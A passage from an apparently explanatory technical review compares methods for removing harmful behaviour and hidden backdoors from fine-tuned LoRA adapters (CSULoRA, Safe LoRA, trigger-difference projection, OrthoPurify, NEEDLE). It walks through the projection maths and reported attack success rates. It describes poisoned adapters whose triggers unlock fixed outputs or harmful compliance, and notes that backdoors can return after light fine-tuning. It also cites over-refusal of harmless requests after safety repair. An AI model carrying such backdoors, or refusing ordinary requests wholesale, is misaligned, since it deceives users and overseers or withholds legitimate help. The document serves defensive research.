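To see the effect, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and both projectors keep only the first coordinate. Each entry of the update is then a block of its own:

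```
ΔW = [ 1.00  1.00 ]      energies:  [ 1  1 ]
     [ 1.00  2.65 ]                 [ 1  7 ]

E_ref = 1 + 0.05 · 10 = 1.5
λ₂ = λ₃ = 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67      γ₂ = γ₃ = 0.6
λ₄      = 7/1.5 ≈ 4.67      γ₄ ≈ 0.18

Corrected update = [ 1.00  0.60 ]
                   [ 0.60  0.47 ]
```

The largest entry becomes the smallest because the penalty grows with a block's energy. The total energy falls from 10 to 1.94, which reduces the update's norm to 44% of its original value.

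The constant β keeps the penalties from becoming very large when the first block is nearly empty. Even if all the energy lay in one penalized block, λ would be 20, and CSULoRA would keep 1/21 of that block, or about 5%. Both β and the 95% cutoff are choices, although the researchers present the method as free of tunable settings, and the paper tests no other values. In the example, a β of 0.5 would raise γ₄ from 0.18 to 0.46.

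These formulas shrink a useful skill outside the subspace exactly as much as a harmful behavior in the same place, because they don't measure harm.

### Returning to the original rank

Rescaling the blocks can double the rank of the update from r to 2r, because the part with outputs inside the subspace uses the r columns of P_out B and the part with outputs outside it uses the r columns of (I − P_out)B.

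The final truncation to rank r partly undoes the correction. Take an update of rank one in which all four blocks have equal energy:

```
[ 1  1 ]   shrink   [ 1.00  0.55 ]   truncate   [ 0.94  0.63 ]
[ 1  1 ]     →      [ 0.55  0.55 ]      →       [ 0.63  0.42 ]
 rank 1                rank 2                      rank 1
```

Truncation reduces the entry that the formula had preserved and enlarges two that the formula had shrunk. The proof that the first block is preserved exactly therefore applies to the corrected update before truncation, not to the file the user loads. A user who can accept an adapter of rank 2r could skip truncation and keep the corrected update exactly.

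### The results on Llama and Gemma

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues first tried the usual tests of skill, such as summarizing dialogues, but the models scored about the same with and without fine-tuning. So they switched to IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit formatting instructions.

They trained adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it on 20,000 examples, 19,000 of them ordinary and 1,000 unsafe. The adapters had rank 16 and covered the four attention matrices in each layer. To measure ASR, the researchers used the harmful requests in AdvBench. These are the results for the methods that work on a finished adapter or model:

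| What the user loads | Llama score | Llama ASR | Llama gain kept | Gemma score | Gemma ASR | Gemma gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 73.57 | 2.69% | 0% | 76.50 | 2.50% | 0% |
| Original adapter | 82.96 | 60.58% | 100% | 84.42 | 48.85% | 100% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.89 | 62.12% | 78% | 85.06 | 4.04% | 108% |
| SPLoRA | 81.21 | 52.31% | 81% | 86.77 | 50.19% | 130% |
| RESTA | 66.47 | 5.19% | −76% | 63.57 | 6.54% | −163% |
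| CSULoRA | 79.20 | 1.73% | 60% | 85.78 | 1.35% | 117% |

On Llama, CSULoRA kept 5.63 of the 9.39 points the adapter had added. Safe LoRA and SPLoRA, which deletes the updates of whole layers, kept more of the skill but left most of the harm in place. The researchers also multiply the task score by the share of harmful requests that fail. On this combined score, CSULoRA was the only correction that did better than discarding the adapter. It scored 77.83, compared with 71.59 for Llama without an adapter and 63.02 for RESTA, the next best correction.

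The Gemma figures above 100% are harder to interpret. Shrinking an update might have removed some of the damage done by the unsafe examples, or the differences might be noise. The gain was only 7.92 points, so a one-point change in the score moves the share by about 13 percentage points.

RESTA has the opposite weakness to Safe LoRA's on Llama. The researchers added its safety vector at half strength, and the vector's size does not depend on the adapter, so a harmless adapter gets as large a correction as a dangerous one. On Gemma, as on Llama, the vector did more than cancel the adapter's effects.

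*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports a milder effect. On eight public fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, RESTA raised an average safety score from 50.9 to 56.7 out of 100 and lowered a general score from 7.3 to 6.8. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but RESTA evidently doesn't have to be as destructive as it was in the CSULoRA experiment. The vector's strength is adjustable, and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested only one setting.

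### Why Safe LoRA failed on one model and worked on the other

The researchers ran Safe LoRA on both models with a threshold of 0.5, the default in its released code. They also tried 0.35, but this selected very few updates and made almost no difference. At 0.5, the Llama adapter's task score fell by two points, which shows that Safe LoRA changed the adapter, but the attack success rate rose slightly.

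One likely reason is that a fixed threshold is stricter in some models than in others, because the similarity score depends on how V's energy is spread across output directions as well as on the adapter. Suppose V has equal strength in a fraction f of the output directions and none in the rest. An update with no preference for any direction then has a similarity of about √f. Safe LoRA would replace this update if f were 0.1 (a score of 0.32) but keep it if f were 0.5 (a score of 0.71), although the update is no safer in the second case. The threshold may have caught more of the harmful updates in Gemma, but this is a guess because the paper does not report how many updates Safe LoRA replaced in either model.

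The size of V may also have contributed, since it affects how much C shrinks a selected update. Safe LoRA is also not reliable on Gemma models in general, since Hsu and colleagues measured a 32% attack success rate after using it to correct an earlier Gemma model.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues conclude that soft attenuation is more reliable than hard projection or pruning. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of softness, because CSULoRA edits every update while Safe LoRA edits only those below the threshold. Running Safe LoRA on every update would show whether CSULoRA's softer correction matters or only the fact that it edits more updates.

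### What the experiment did not measure

The researchers tested their own method with a single training seed. The drop from 60.58% to 1.73% is far too large to dismiss as noise, but CSULoRA's advantage over the untouched Llama model is only five of AdvBench's 520 prompts.

The list of refusal patterns includes phrases such as "it is illegal", so a harmful answer that contained a legal warning could count as a refusal. The experiment included no hidden triggers, so it provides no evidence about backdoors.

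A more important omission is a test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) mixed examples of safe behavior, mostly refusals, into the training of Mistral-7B. The attack success rate fell from 52.1% before this training to 1.0% after it, but over-refusal rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Scores on the tasks being taught stayed close to those from ordinary fine-tuning, so neither these scores nor the attack success rate revealed the problem. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes a repaired model that refused 98% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones. CSULoRA might not have this side effect, since it only weakens an adapter and adds no refusals, but a test on harmless requests would be easy to run.

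### Is the direction doing any work?

CSULoRA both shrinks an update and changes its direction, so either change could explain its success. A simple control can separate the two effects by scaling the original update down to the same norm, keeping its direction, and measuring refusals again.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* compares a projection like Safe LoRA's with simply shrinking the adapter. It reports that shrinking restored refusals as well as the projection did in tests against attackers who had adapted to the defense. This supports the suspicion that Safe LoRA works mainly by weakening the adapter, at least in those tests.

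Marchenko Breneur and colleagues did not run the control on CSULoRA. A user can run it without special software by lowering each update's scaling factor α until the update's norm matches the corrected version's. In the two-by-two example, where the correction reduced the norm to 44%, this means multiplying the original update by 0.44. If the model refused as often and performed the task as well with the weakened adapter as with the corrected one, the user would not need V, the projectors or the second checkpoint.

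### Safe LoRA in other researchers' tests

Several groups have used Safe LoRA as a baseline, with widely varying results. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), it lowered the share of harmful responses from 25.5% to 11.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and left none on Llama-2-7B. *SafeGene* (2026) compares methods on the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B checkpoints, using the rival methods' default settings. The average attack success rate was 40.63% after Safe LoRA and 37.75% after SafeMERGE, which merges selected layers with those of the safe model. Both papers introduce a competing method, and neither reports tuning Safe LoRA's threshold for each model.

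*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) tested Safe LoRA on Qwen-3.5-4B. Ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics raised accuracy from 17.0% to 63.3% and the harm score from 0.350 to 0.637. Safe LoRA brought the harm score back to 0.358, but accuracy fell to 13.5%. Discarding the fine-tuning would have given slightly better results on both measures. On a simpler task, classifying the sentiment of sentences, Safe LoRA kept about a third of a three-point gain.

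Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who had no rival method to promote, trained four models on four harmless tasks, with and without Safe LoRA, and varied the rank, the adapted layers and the number of training passes. When they chose the most accurate version with and without Safe LoRA for each model and task, Safe LoRA had the lower rate of harmful answers in 11 of the 16 combinations, although one of those differences was only 0.02 points. It had the higher accuracy in four of the 16.

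Safe LoRA's results depended heavily on the version chosen. On school mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate Safe LoRA version kept 97% of the gain and gave harmful answers to 3.18% of the test requests, compared with 6.93% for ordinary LoRA. The safest version gave harmful answers to 2.50% but kept only 17% of the gain. On science questions with Qwen-3-8B, the most accurate Safe LoRA version gave harmful answers to 9.74% of requests, compared with 5.71% for ordinary LoRA. The selected versions may differ in rank or training time, so these are not strict before-and-after comparisons, but they suggest that users should test several settings instead of trusting a default.

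### An outside test of CSULoRA

CSULoRA did much worse in *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on adapters trained without any safety examples for eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. The paper's own method, NeWTral, is a set of neural networks trained on pairs of adapters, one with safety training and one without. The networks then rewrite new adapters to resemble the safe kind.

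| Correction | Model under the adapter | ASR, original adapter | ASR, corrected | Knowledge retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLoRA | Instruction-tuned | 54.14% | 46.78% | 73.18 |
| CSULoRA | Instruction-tuned | 54.14% | 43.63% | 68.02 |
| Safe LoRA | Pre-trained only | 71.39% | 53.71% | 65.59 |
| NeWTral | Pre-trained only | 71.39% | 10.46% | 87.35 |

CSULoRA removed 19% of the attack success, compared with 97% in its original Llama experiment. The two studies used different adapters, harmful prompts and judges, so we can't attribute the gap to one cause. Training intensity may explain part of it. Arazzi and colleagues used rank 32, a learning rate four times that of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, and up to 500 passes through the data, compared with three. CSULoRA's shrinkage factors depend only on the proportions between the blocks, so doubling the size of an update without changing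 those proportions also doubles the size of the corrected update. Intensive training could therefore leave enough of the update after correction to keep the model from refusing.

The table also has no row for the instruction-tuned model without an adapter, so it doesn't show how low the attack success rate could have gone. The knowledge score measures how closely the corrected adapter's answers resemble those of the original, not the share of the gain kept, and two competent answers to the same question will be somewhat alike anyway. The Safe LoRA row should be read with particular caution because Arazzi and colleagues gave that method a safe adapter from the same field, while the published method uses two checkpoints of the model.

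Arazzi and colleagues explain the failures by measuring what safety training changes in each field. They subtracted each unsafe adapter's update from its safe counterpart's and compared the differences across fields. The average cosine similarity was 0.028, so the change that makes a medical adapter safe is nearly orthogonal to the change that makes a legal one safe. A single correction vector could hardly work for both. But CSULoRA uses a subspace with many directions, and the researchers acknowledge that their measurement does not rule out a larger subspace covering several fields.

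NeWTral also achieved a much smaller improvement on 14 adapters downloaded from Hugging Face than in the table. It reduced the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent from 49.2% to 34.9%.

### An audit of the evidence

In *Acceptance Cards*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) argue that a drop in harmful behavior does not by itself show that a defense works. The drop could come from sampling noise, quirks of the test subjects, a general loss of ability, or a mechanism that fails on other tasks. They propose four checks. The improvement must be statistically reliable, extend to new content, involve the kind of weight change the defense is supposed to make, and carry over to a task with a different structure.

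*Acceptance Cards* reports that none of the 46 test cases it audited on Gemma-2-2B-it passed all four checks. An earlier version, *A Minimum Acceptance Standard for Safe Fine-Tuning Defense Evaluations*, covered 43 cases from nine families of defenses, and the best of them passed only two checks. Konrad's group also evaluated a recipe like Safe LoRA with the original projection code, and it did not meet the standard. The audit covers one small model and was still under peer review. A defense could also reduce harm on one task and still miss this strict standard by failing only the transfer check.

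## How can a backdoor's direction be found and projected out?

Safe LoRA and CSULoRA rely on the alignment difference, which helps little against a backdoor unrelated to refusals. Fu and Gao's trigger-difference projection finds the direction by running the adapter with and without added phrases. It requires no training, and the defender does not need to know the trigger, because phrases such as "thank you" give nearly the same direction as the trigger does.

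### The procedure

The defender starts with 12 clean instructions, such as a request to back up a database, and six phrases to attach to them. That makes 12 plain prompts and 72 extended ones. For each adapted weight matrix (a module), let z be the input vector averaged over the tokens of a prompt. The defender then computes:

```
d  =  BA z(prompt + phrase)  −  BA z(prompt)      one difference per pair, 72 in all
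D  =  the 72 differences as rows, minus their average
u  =  the strongest output direction of D, from its SVD
B  ←  (I − uuᵀ) B
```

The matrix A and the base weights stay unchanged. The defender can remove several of the strongest directions instead of one. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model with 168 modules, running the 84 prompts took 3.8 seconds on a laptop graphics card, and the linear algebra took another second.

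Each module needs its own direction u. Fu and Gao tried a single shared direction for all modules with the same output width, but its cosine similarity to a module's own direction was only 0.08 to 0.14. Projecting out the shared direction left at least 98% of the difference energy in place, and the ASR was 24.2%, compared with 0% for separate directions.

Because the second step subtracts the average, u describes how the change in output varies from one pair to another, not the change that all pairs share. If the six phrases include the trigger and some harmless ones, D keeps the difference between them. When the trigger is the only phrase, D keeps only the variation between the 12 instructions, and if the trigger moved the output by exactly the same amount on every prompt, every row would equal the average and D would be zero. The projection also worked with the trigger as the only phrase,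 which is a first hint that u depends less on the trigger than on the adapter.

### Why the direction lies in the column space of B

Both terms of the difference contain B, so we can take it out as a common factor:

```
d = B a,   where   a = A ( z(prompt + phrase) − z(prompt) )

  = a₁ · (first column of B) + … + a_r · (last column of B)
```

The phrase's effect on the model has to pass through the r numbers in a, which B turns into a weighted sum of its columns. The set of all such sums is the column space of B. The average of the differences and every row of D are in this space, and so is u, because it is a combination of those rows. For a rank-8 adapter, the search for a backdoor direction is therefore limited to at most eight dimensions, even if the layer has thousands of outputs.

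Removing u therefore always removes something from B and lowers its rank by one. A direction chosen without reference to B would lie mostly outside B's column space. In a layer with 896 outputs, a random direction has on average 8/896, or 0.9%, of its energy in the column space of a rank-8 adapter. After Fu and Gao removed random directions, the ASR was 72.9%, up from 60.4% before the edit.

This follows from algebra alone, and it holds for a clean adapter as well as a poisoned one. It narrows down where u can be but does not show that the backdoor depends on u.

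### Why "thank you" finds nearly the same direction

B strengthens some directions more than others, and this pulls the output toward its strongest direction whatever the phrase. Suppose B has singular values 3 and 1, and write each vector in terms of the matching singular directions. A phrase changes the numbers entering B by (1, 1), which favors neither direction:

```
change entering B:   (1, 1)                     45° from the strongest direction
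change leaving B:    (3 · 1, 1 · 1) = (3, 1)
new angle:           arctan(1/3) ≈ 18°
```

The first part of Fu and Gao's Theorem 1 turns this into a general bound. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values of B, then for any phrase:

```
tan(angle after B)  ≤  (σ₂/σ₁) · tan(angle before B)
```

The two sides are equal when there are only two singular values, as in the example. The theorem excludes changes such as (0, 1), which have no component along the strongest direction and so cannot gain one.

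Fu and Gao checked the inequality on 11,880 combinations of module and prompt, and it held every time. This confirms that their code is correct but is not evidence for the defense, because the inequality is true of any matrix. The measured singular values and angles are more informative. In the poisoned 0.5B adapter, the median σ₂ was 67% of σ₁, a much smaller gap than in the example. After a polite phrase, the change in a module's output was not close to B's strongest direction, typically lying 54° from it.

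The close agreement appears only when the defender combines all 72 differences. SVD ranks directions by energy, which is squared magnitude, so a 3 to 1 ratio in magnitude becomes 9 to 1. If the changes entering B varied equally in every direction, D and B would have the same strongest direction, however small the gap between the singular values. In the poisoned adapter, the median cosine between u and B's strongest direction was 0.92 (an angle of 23°) with polite phrases and 0.88 (28°) with a set of phrases that included the true trigger. Two random directions in eight dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.3.

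The second part of the theorem bounds the angle for the combined direction:

```
sin(angle between u and B's strongest direction)  ≤  σ₁σ₂‖Σ‖ / (σ₁²κ₁ − σ₂²κ₂)
```

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the changes entering B, and ‖Σ‖ is its largest eigenvalue. κ₁ is the variance of those changes along the input side of B's strongest direction, and κ₂ is the largest variance along the input side of any of B's other directions. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive, and it is loose. With singular values 3 and 1 and changes that vary equally in all directions, it gives 3/8, which allows an angle of up to 22°, although the true angle is zero. When the second singular value is 0.67 times the first, the right-hand side is above 1, so the bound rules out no angle. The case for using harmless phrases therefore rests on the measured cosines, which were also high in Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.97)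 and InternLM2.5-1.8B (0.95).

The explanation also depends on how the adapter's author factored the update, because the same ΔW can come with a different B, whose strongest direction may be far from u. The choice of factors doesn't change u or the part of the update that the projection removes, since the differences d depend only on BA and the inputs.

The theorem explains why almost any phrase leads to a dominant direction of the adapter, but only experiments can show whether the backdoor needs that direction. Fu and Gao interpret u as a kind of switch that suppresses the normal reply in favor of a fixed template. In Spark-X2.6-4B, one of the models they tested, the exact trigger still worked every time after they removed u. Clean adapters also have a dominant direction, so the same procedure will damage them.

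### How well it works right after the edit

Fu and Gao trained rank-8 adapters on all seven weight matrices in each layer, using the mixture of 1,000 benign and 50 poisoned instructions described earlier. They then removed one direction from each module and measured the ASR without any further training, which they call the static ASR. The suffix test attaches 20 different phrases to 12 instructions, for 240 queries in total:

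| Model | Exact trigger, before | 20 suffixes, before | 20 suffixes, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 60.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4-bit weights | 100% | 34.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit weights | 100% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit weights | 100% | 12.9% | 0% |
| InternLM2.5-1.8B, 4-bit weights | 100% | 5.4% | 0% |

Some zeros in the last column are stronger evidence than others. The exact trigger is one of the 20 suffixes, so it accounts for 12 of the 240 queries. On the 3B model, 5.4% is 13 successes, 12 of which presumably came from the exact trigger. Almost nothing else triggered the backdoor in that model, so the other 228 queries provide little evidence about whether the projection worked.

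Zero successes in 12 queries is compatible, at the usual one-sided 95% level, with a backdoor that still works more than a fifth of the time. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in 12 independent attempts is (1 − p)¹², which falls to 5% when p is about 22%.

The evidence for the 0.5B model is much better. The 240-query test reuses the 12 instructions from which the defender computes u, so Fu and Gao added a test with 50 new instructions and 20 suffixes each. The ASR on these 1,000 queries fell from 70.3% to 0%. Chance cannot explain this drop, because each instruction can contribute at most 20 successes, so the original 703 came from at least 36 of the 50 instructions, and none succeeded afterward. If all 1,000 queries were independent, the remaining success rate would be below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But queries that share an instruction are likely to succeed or fail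 together. If each instruction counts as one observation, up to 5.8% of similar instructions might still activate the backdoor with some suffix, at the same confidence level.

To find out how much the defender needs to know, Fu and Gao used the adapter with three triggers and three different commands. They computed u from four sets of phrases:

| Phrases used to find u | ASR, true triggers | ASR, 1,000 queries | Reduction in B's norm |
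|---|---|---|---|
| None (original adapter) | 94.4% | 61.8% | – |
| All three triggers and three generic phrases | 0% | 0% | 21.5% |
| One of the three triggers | 0% | 0.1% | 19.8% |
| Six guessed symbols, such as "###" | 0% | 0% | 22.3% |
| Six polite phrases, such as "thank you" | 0% | 0% | 21.9% |

The polite phrases, which were in Chinese, worked as well as full knowledge of the triggers. The 0.1% in the second set is a single query. The three triggers affected the model differently, with pairwise cosines of only 0.44 to 0.55 between the changes they produced, but removing one direction per module disabled all three.

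Projecting out a direction computed from polite phrases worked less well against some other kinds of trigger. Fu and Gao poisoned more 0.5B adapters with triggers that were not suffixes and again computed u from polite phrases. The projection lowered the ASR from 100% to 0% for a set of ordinary business phrases, and from 83.3% to 8.3% for a clause placed at the start or in the middle of the prompt. When the trigger was a rhetorical double negative, a style of sentence rather than a fixed phrase, the ASR fell only from 100% to 54.2%, which Fu and Gao attribute to a backdoor spread over several directions. Removing six of the eight directions on both the input and output sides brought the ASR to zero for every kind of trigger, but this leaves at most two of the adapter's eight ranks.

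The choice of layers matters too. The 0.5B model has 24 layers, and the team tried editing only some of its modules:

| Modules edited | ASR on 240 queries |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Layers 1–8 | 68.8% |
| Layers 9–16 | 54.2% |
| Layers 17–24 | 0% |
| Attention modules in all layers | 46.2% |
| Feed-forward modules in all layers | 0% |

These edits differ in size because the feed-forward modules hold most of the adapter's energy. Fu and Gao therefore repeated the comparison with partial projections, I − αuuᵀ with α below 1, scaled so that every edit moved the weights by the same total distance. Editing the last eight layers again gave the lowest ASR, 12.5%, compared with 19.6% for a weaker edit of all layers. Editing only the early or middle layers was worse than not editing at all, raising the ASR to 70.8% and 66.7%, respectively. It also raised the rate at which the backdoor activated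 on clean prompts from 8.3% to 66.7%.

### Is u special, or is any damage enough?

Removing u from every module of the 0.5B adapter shrank B's norm by 19%, which removed about a third of its energy (the squared norm). The paper describes this third as trigger-difference energy, but the arithmetic fits the energy of B. The backdoor may stop working simply because the adapter is weaker, just as Safe LoRA may restore refusals by shrinking updates.

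The test with random directions does not settle this, because removing them barely changes B. A fairer control would remove a random direction from within B's column space, or multiply B by 0.81 to get the same norm. The concern seems real, because one pruning baseline lowered the ASR from 60.4% to 5.4% by deleting two randomly chosen rank components, with a smaller reduction in norm. The backdoor in this adapter was evidently fragile. Trigger-difference projection lowered the ASR to 0% with a single direction and no tuning, but its advantage over cruder damage is smaller than that drop suggests.

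The projection can leave some of the trigger's effect on the adapter even when the ASR falls to 0%. Fu and Gao found that 58% of the norm of the trigger differences remained, and a little fine-tuning on poisoned examples brought the backdoor back.

### Projecting out inputs as well as outputs

Trigger-difference projection edits only what the adapter sends out. Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim's *Backdoor Purification for LoRA-Tuned LLMs via Null-Space Projection* (2026) also restricts what it takes in. The account here follows Fu and Gao's description and replication of the method, not Li and Kim's own paper. The formula is:

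```
ΔW′ = (I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)
```

The columns of U are suspicious output directions, and those of V are suspicious input directions. After the edit, the directions in V are in the update's null space, meaning the update maps them to zero, and the adapter's output has no component along the directions in U. The defender can apply the projector for U to B and the projector for V to A, which keeps the file in its original shape.

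The update used earlier to illustrate singular directions shows what the second projector adds. Let u = (1, 0) be the suspicious output and v = (0, 1) the suspicious input:

```
Original        Outputs only     Both sides

[ 6  −4 ]       [ 0  0 ]         [ 0  0 ]
[ 8   3 ]       [ 8  3 ]         [ 8  0 ]
```

The energy falls from 125 to 73 with one projector and to 64 with both. But the second projector makes no difference if u and v come from the same singular direction. With u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0), the first projection already removes the update's entire response to the first input, which is all the second would remove.

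In the replication, Fu and Gao chose the directions in two ways. In one version, they took u and v from the strongest singular direction of ΔW, which by the argument above is the same as cutting that direction. It held 44.6% of an update's energy on average (21% to 92% across modules), so a little over half remained. In the other version, they measured u and v separately, from the changes in a module's output and input when they added a phrase. Only this version really uses both projectors. Both versions lowered the static ASR to 0%, but Fu and Gao do not report the 240-query or 1,000-query results for either, so there is no evidence that the input side helps before further training.

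Li and Kim also wrote *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (2026), which deals with backdoors in generative models generally and uses a different method. This method creates artificially backdoored variants of the model, combines the resulting weight differences to locate suspicious components, and then fine-tunes the model. It is not a projection, and results for one method do not apply to the other.

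### Comparing the update with a benign one

A defender can examine how an adapter's weights differ from those that training without a backdoor would have produced, instead of probing the adapter with phrases. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces OrthoPurify, which does this for models that answer questions about images.

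The "adapter module" edited in the paper's main experiments is the component that translates image features into a form the language model can process, not a LoRA adapter. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it is a small two-layer network, and in Qwen3-VL-8B, it is the Merger module and some associated layers. The original weights of these components are public, so the defender can subtract them from the suspect weights to get the update ΔW, which a LoRA adapter would provide directly.

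Yang and colleagues first compared poisoned updates with benign ones, using the five strongest input directions of each. For all six attacks they tested on LLaVA, most of the poisoned update's directions lay within 30° of the benign subspace, but one was more than 70° away. They concluded that the attack had "hijacked" this direction. The singular values of the poisoned and benign updates were nearly identical, so the backdoor had changed where the update pointed while barely changing its strength. Removing the hijacked direction lowered the ASR to zero. But keeping only that direction did not preserve the attack, so the backdoor also depends on parts of the update that serve the task.

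In practice, a defender has no benign version for comparison. OrthoPurify makes a rough substitute by fine-tuning the original weights on 64 clean examples for eight steps. This is far too little training to learn the task, but it is enough to identify which directions benign training uses. After two steps, the hijacked directions found with the substitute had a cosine similarity of over 0.97 with those found from a fully trained benign model.

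To compare the updates, the defender takes the ten strongest input directions of each and computes the principal angles between the two subspaces. These come from a second SVD:

```
V_s, V_b  =  strongest input directions of the suspect and benign updates, as columns
V_sᵀ V_b  =  P · diag(cos θ₁, cos θ₂, …) · Qᵀ
H         =  V_s times the columns of P whose angle θ is above 50°
ΔW        ←  ΔW (I − HHᵀ)
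```

Suppose the suspect update uses the input directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), while the benign update uses (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0.98). The cosines between the paired directions are 1 and 0.2, so the angles are 0° and 78°. The updates share the first direction, but the suspect update's second direction is nearly absent from the benign update, so the defender projects it out. The edited update then no longer responds to input along (0, 1, 0).

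The experiments covered two models, two tasks and six attacks in which a visual pattern made the model output a fixed phrase. Before the defense, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 82% and 100%. OrthoPurify reduced it to 0% in all 24 combinations. None of the four other methods was reliable. For example, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left the ASR above 83% for five of the six attacks when LLaVA was captioning images.

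Performance on clean images mostly held up. In one captioning test, the score rose from 107.7 to 130.1 because the backdoor training had harmed the model's captions. The largest drop was in a LLaVA question-answering test, from 70.2 to 61.4. The main results don't include scores for the models before fine-tuning, so we cannot calculate what share of the gain from fine-tuning was kept.

There is a little evidence that the method works on LoRA updates. In a supplementary test, Yang and colleagues used LoRA to train LLaVA-7B with two of the attacks. OrthoPurify lowered the ASR from 100% to 0% for one attack and 1.56% for the other, and the captioning scores changed by less than one point. The paper lists this test among those that train only the adapter module, which suggests that the LoRA matrices modified the image component and not the language model. The test does not cover a text adapter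 with a hidden phrase.

The method would also need some changes for a small text adapter. A rank-8 update has only eight directions, so the defender could not take ten, and comparing all eight would not filter out the weak ones. The defender would need clean examples of the adapter's task. A backdoor-free adapter trained on unusual data might have directions that the short benign training does not reveal, and OrthoPurify would remove them.

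### Protecting refusals when the trigger is known

Projecting out a backdoor's direction can make a model less safe if that direction also supports refusals. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, found this in a backdoored Qwen3-4B model. The backdoor changed the sentiment of the model's answers and had no obvious connection to harmful requests, but projecting out its direction made the model more likely to comply with them.

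The problem arose because the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions that control refusal. Protecting only the main refusal direction did not solve it, because most of the overlap was with weaker ones. This fits evidence from other research that safety-related directions are not separate from the rest of what a model does.

Huo and colleagues report a related pattern in adapters. On Llama-3.1-8B, five backdoored adapters rotated the model's refusal direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter did. Those backdoors were designed to unlock harmful answers, so an effect on refusals is less surprising. Steering the model back toward the base model's refusal direction only partly disabled the backdoors, reducing the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 76.8% to 39.0%.

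Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, assumes that the defender has already identified the trigger and can produce triggered prompts at will, but has neither the poisoned data nor a clean copy of the model. It edits the weights of the whole model, not an adapter. For each edited layer, the defender needs one backdoor direction and a set of refusal directions.

The defender computes the backdoor direction b from the model's internal activations, averaged over the tokens of its responses. The defender subtracts the average for ordinary prompts from the average for triggered ones, removes any component along the ordinary average, and scales the result to length one. The main refusal direction comes from a similar comparison between refusals and compliant answers to harmful prompts. To capture more of the variation, the defender compares individual pairs of answers and takes the three strongest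 remaining directions from an SVD. These three and the main refusal direction are perpendicular and form the four columns of a matrix R.

The edit applies to the two matrices through which each layer adds its results to the model's running state, one in the attention part and one in the feed-forward part:

```
c  =  (I − RRᵀ) b                    the part of b outside the refusal subspace
W  ←  W − c (bᵀW) / ‖c‖²
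```

Since bᵀc equals ‖c‖², the new matrix satisfies bᵀW = 0, so its output has no component along the backdoor direction. Its output along the refusal directions stays the same, because c is perpendicular to every column of R and RᵀW therefore does not change.

Take the same two-by-two matrix, now as a weight matrix of the model, with b = (0.6, 0.8) and a single refusal direction (1, 0):

```
Original        Plain projection     NEEDLE

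[ 6  −4 ]       [ 0  −4 ]            [  6.0  −4.0 ]
[ 8   3 ]       [ 0   3 ]            [ −4.5   3.0 ]
```

Both edits remove the output along b. For NEEDLE, 0.6 · 6 + 0.8 · (−4.5) = 0. Plain projection also deletes the 6 in the first row, which contributes to the refusal direction, while NEEDLE changes only the second row. NEEDLE's edit is larger, with an energy of 156 compared with 100 for plain projection, because dividing by ‖c‖² magnifies the change as b's overlap with the refusal subspace grows. If b lay entirely inside that subspace, c would be zero and no edit could meet both conditions.

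The conditions hold for each matrix separately, but editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, so the model's refusals can still drift. The defender therefore works through layers 12 to 34 in order and recomputes the activations after each one. A second small correction to the feed-forward matrix then brings the activations along the refusal directions back toward their original values. The defender finds this correction by ridge regression, a form of least-squares fitting that penalizes large weights, constrained to add nothing along b.

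Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on several model families and types of attack. They report that it had the lowest average ASR of the defenses they compared, including 0% on attacks that insert malicious code. They also report that it changed the model's output probabilities on ordinary prompts the least, with minimal changes in capability and safety. The paper was still under peer review.

A user could merge an untrusted adapter into the base model and then apply NEEDLE, but NEEDLE was designed for a different situation. This user has a clean base model and could discard the adapter, so the share of gain kept would matter more than the ASR alone. NEEDLE would also remove the base model's own output along b, whereas trigger-difference projection can only remove what the adapter added. A user who doesn't know the trigger would have to find it first.

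Fu and Gao include a version of NEEDLE in their adapter experiments, where it did badly, leaving an ASR of 27.5% on the 240-query test and 33.5% on 1,000 queries. But their version protects the main direction of the adapter's output on clean prompts instead of the refusal directions, and it projects out c instead of using the formula above. In the two-by-two example, projecting out c would leave the rows (6, −4) and (0, 0), which still produce an output of (3.6, −2.4) along b.

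This difference explains much of the failure. The clean and trigger directions in the adapters had an average squared cosine of 0.55, so projecting out c left 55% of the main trigger direction's energy in place. Fu and Gao attribute this heavy overlap to the small column space, where clean and triggered behavior have to share eight dimensions. The original formula would remove the trigger direction completely, but with this much overlap the edit would need about 2.2 times the energy of a plain projection. It is not known how much of the adapter's skill would survive such an edit.

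## Does cutting singular directions or rank components remove a backdoor?

Most of the defenses described so far choose what to remove by comparing the adapter with a reference, such as a safety-trained model, a benign update or the adapter's own output on a different prompt. A simpler approach splits the update into singular directions, rank components or whole-layer updates and deletes some of them. This works only if most of the backdoor lies in a few of these pieces and the defender can tell which ones.

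### Why ordinary truncation can miss a backdoor

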